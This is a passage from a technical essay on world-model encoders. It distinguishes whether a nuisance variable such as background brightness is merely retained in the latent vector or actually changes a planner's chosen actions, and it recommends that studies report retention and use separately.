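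Redundant copies can't hide an effect here, because the encoder updates all of them. The vectors also come from the encoder itself, and they are within the range the model has seen if the backgrounds are familiar. But many planners choose candidate actions at random, so two runs on the same frame can produce different plans. The control is to run the planner repeatedly on identical frames and measure how much its choices vary. Changing the joint angle by a known amount gives a second reference point, the size of a relevant variable's effect.

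This test measures the total effect of the background but does not show which part of z carries it. Combining the test with erasure can help identify that part. If changing the background alters the plan, but erasing brightness from z makes this effect disappear, then the effect depends on the information that the erasure removed.

Two encoders with identical probe scores show why plans are worth testing. Suppose that the planner minimizes the squared distance to an encoded goal image with angle s* and brightness n*, and that its actions control the angle s but not the brightness n. The squared distances are

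(s − s*)² + (n − n*)² for z = (s, n)

(s − s* + 3(n − n*))² + (n − n*)² for z = (s + 3n, n).

With the first encoder, the brightness adds the same amount to every plan's distance, so the planner still brings the arm to s*. With the second, the planner brings the arm to s* − 3(n − n*). If the current background is 0.5 brighter than the one in the goal image, the arm ends up 1.5 units from the goal. Both encoders have a nuisance R-squared of 1, but the background affects the chosen plan only with the second.

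### Retained now, used later

The second encoder would pass the test if every goal image had the same background as the current frame, because n − n* would be zero. The error would appear only when the goal image came from another room. A finding that a model doesn't use a nuisance therefore applies only to the conditions tested, which should include backgrounds that differ from the goal's and from those in the training data.

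Fine-tuning can also make an unused variable matter. In Liao and Cao's pendulum experiment, training a new output head was enough to make energy affect the output, without changing the features that encoded it. The same could happen with a nuisance. Suppose someone trains a reward predictor on a frozen world model, using recordings in which the successful attempts happened to take place in bright rooms. The predictor can learn to predict higher reward in bright rooms only if z contains the brightness or something correlated with it.

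In another experiment, they linked which variable a model uses to its accuracy on new data. They compared twelve models on a task with a misleading shortcut. A probe could read the correct variable from all twelve with an R-squared of 1.00, but six of the models relied on the shortcut, and their accuracy on new data was 0.14. The other six used the correct variable and reached 1.00. A score based on the swap test correlated with accuracy at 0.97, though this mostly reflects the difference between two distinct groups. These probes read the relevant variable, so they couldn't show which models were also using something irrelevant.

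Studies should report retention and use separately. The retention result is the nuisance R-squared, or conditional U if the nuisance is correlated with the relevant variables. The use result is how changing the nuisance affects a named output, such as the chosen action, along with the range of changes tested and the effect of the control. If the test was an erasure, the use result should also include the score of a new probe on the edited vectors.

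Whether the retention score or the measured effect on plans matters more depends on how the model will be used. If the encoder is frozen, the planner is fixed, and the model will face only familiar backgrounds, a retained nuisance with no measurable effect on plans may be acceptable. If other people will fine-tune the encoder or combine it with new components, the retention score is more informative, because nobody can test every future use in advance.
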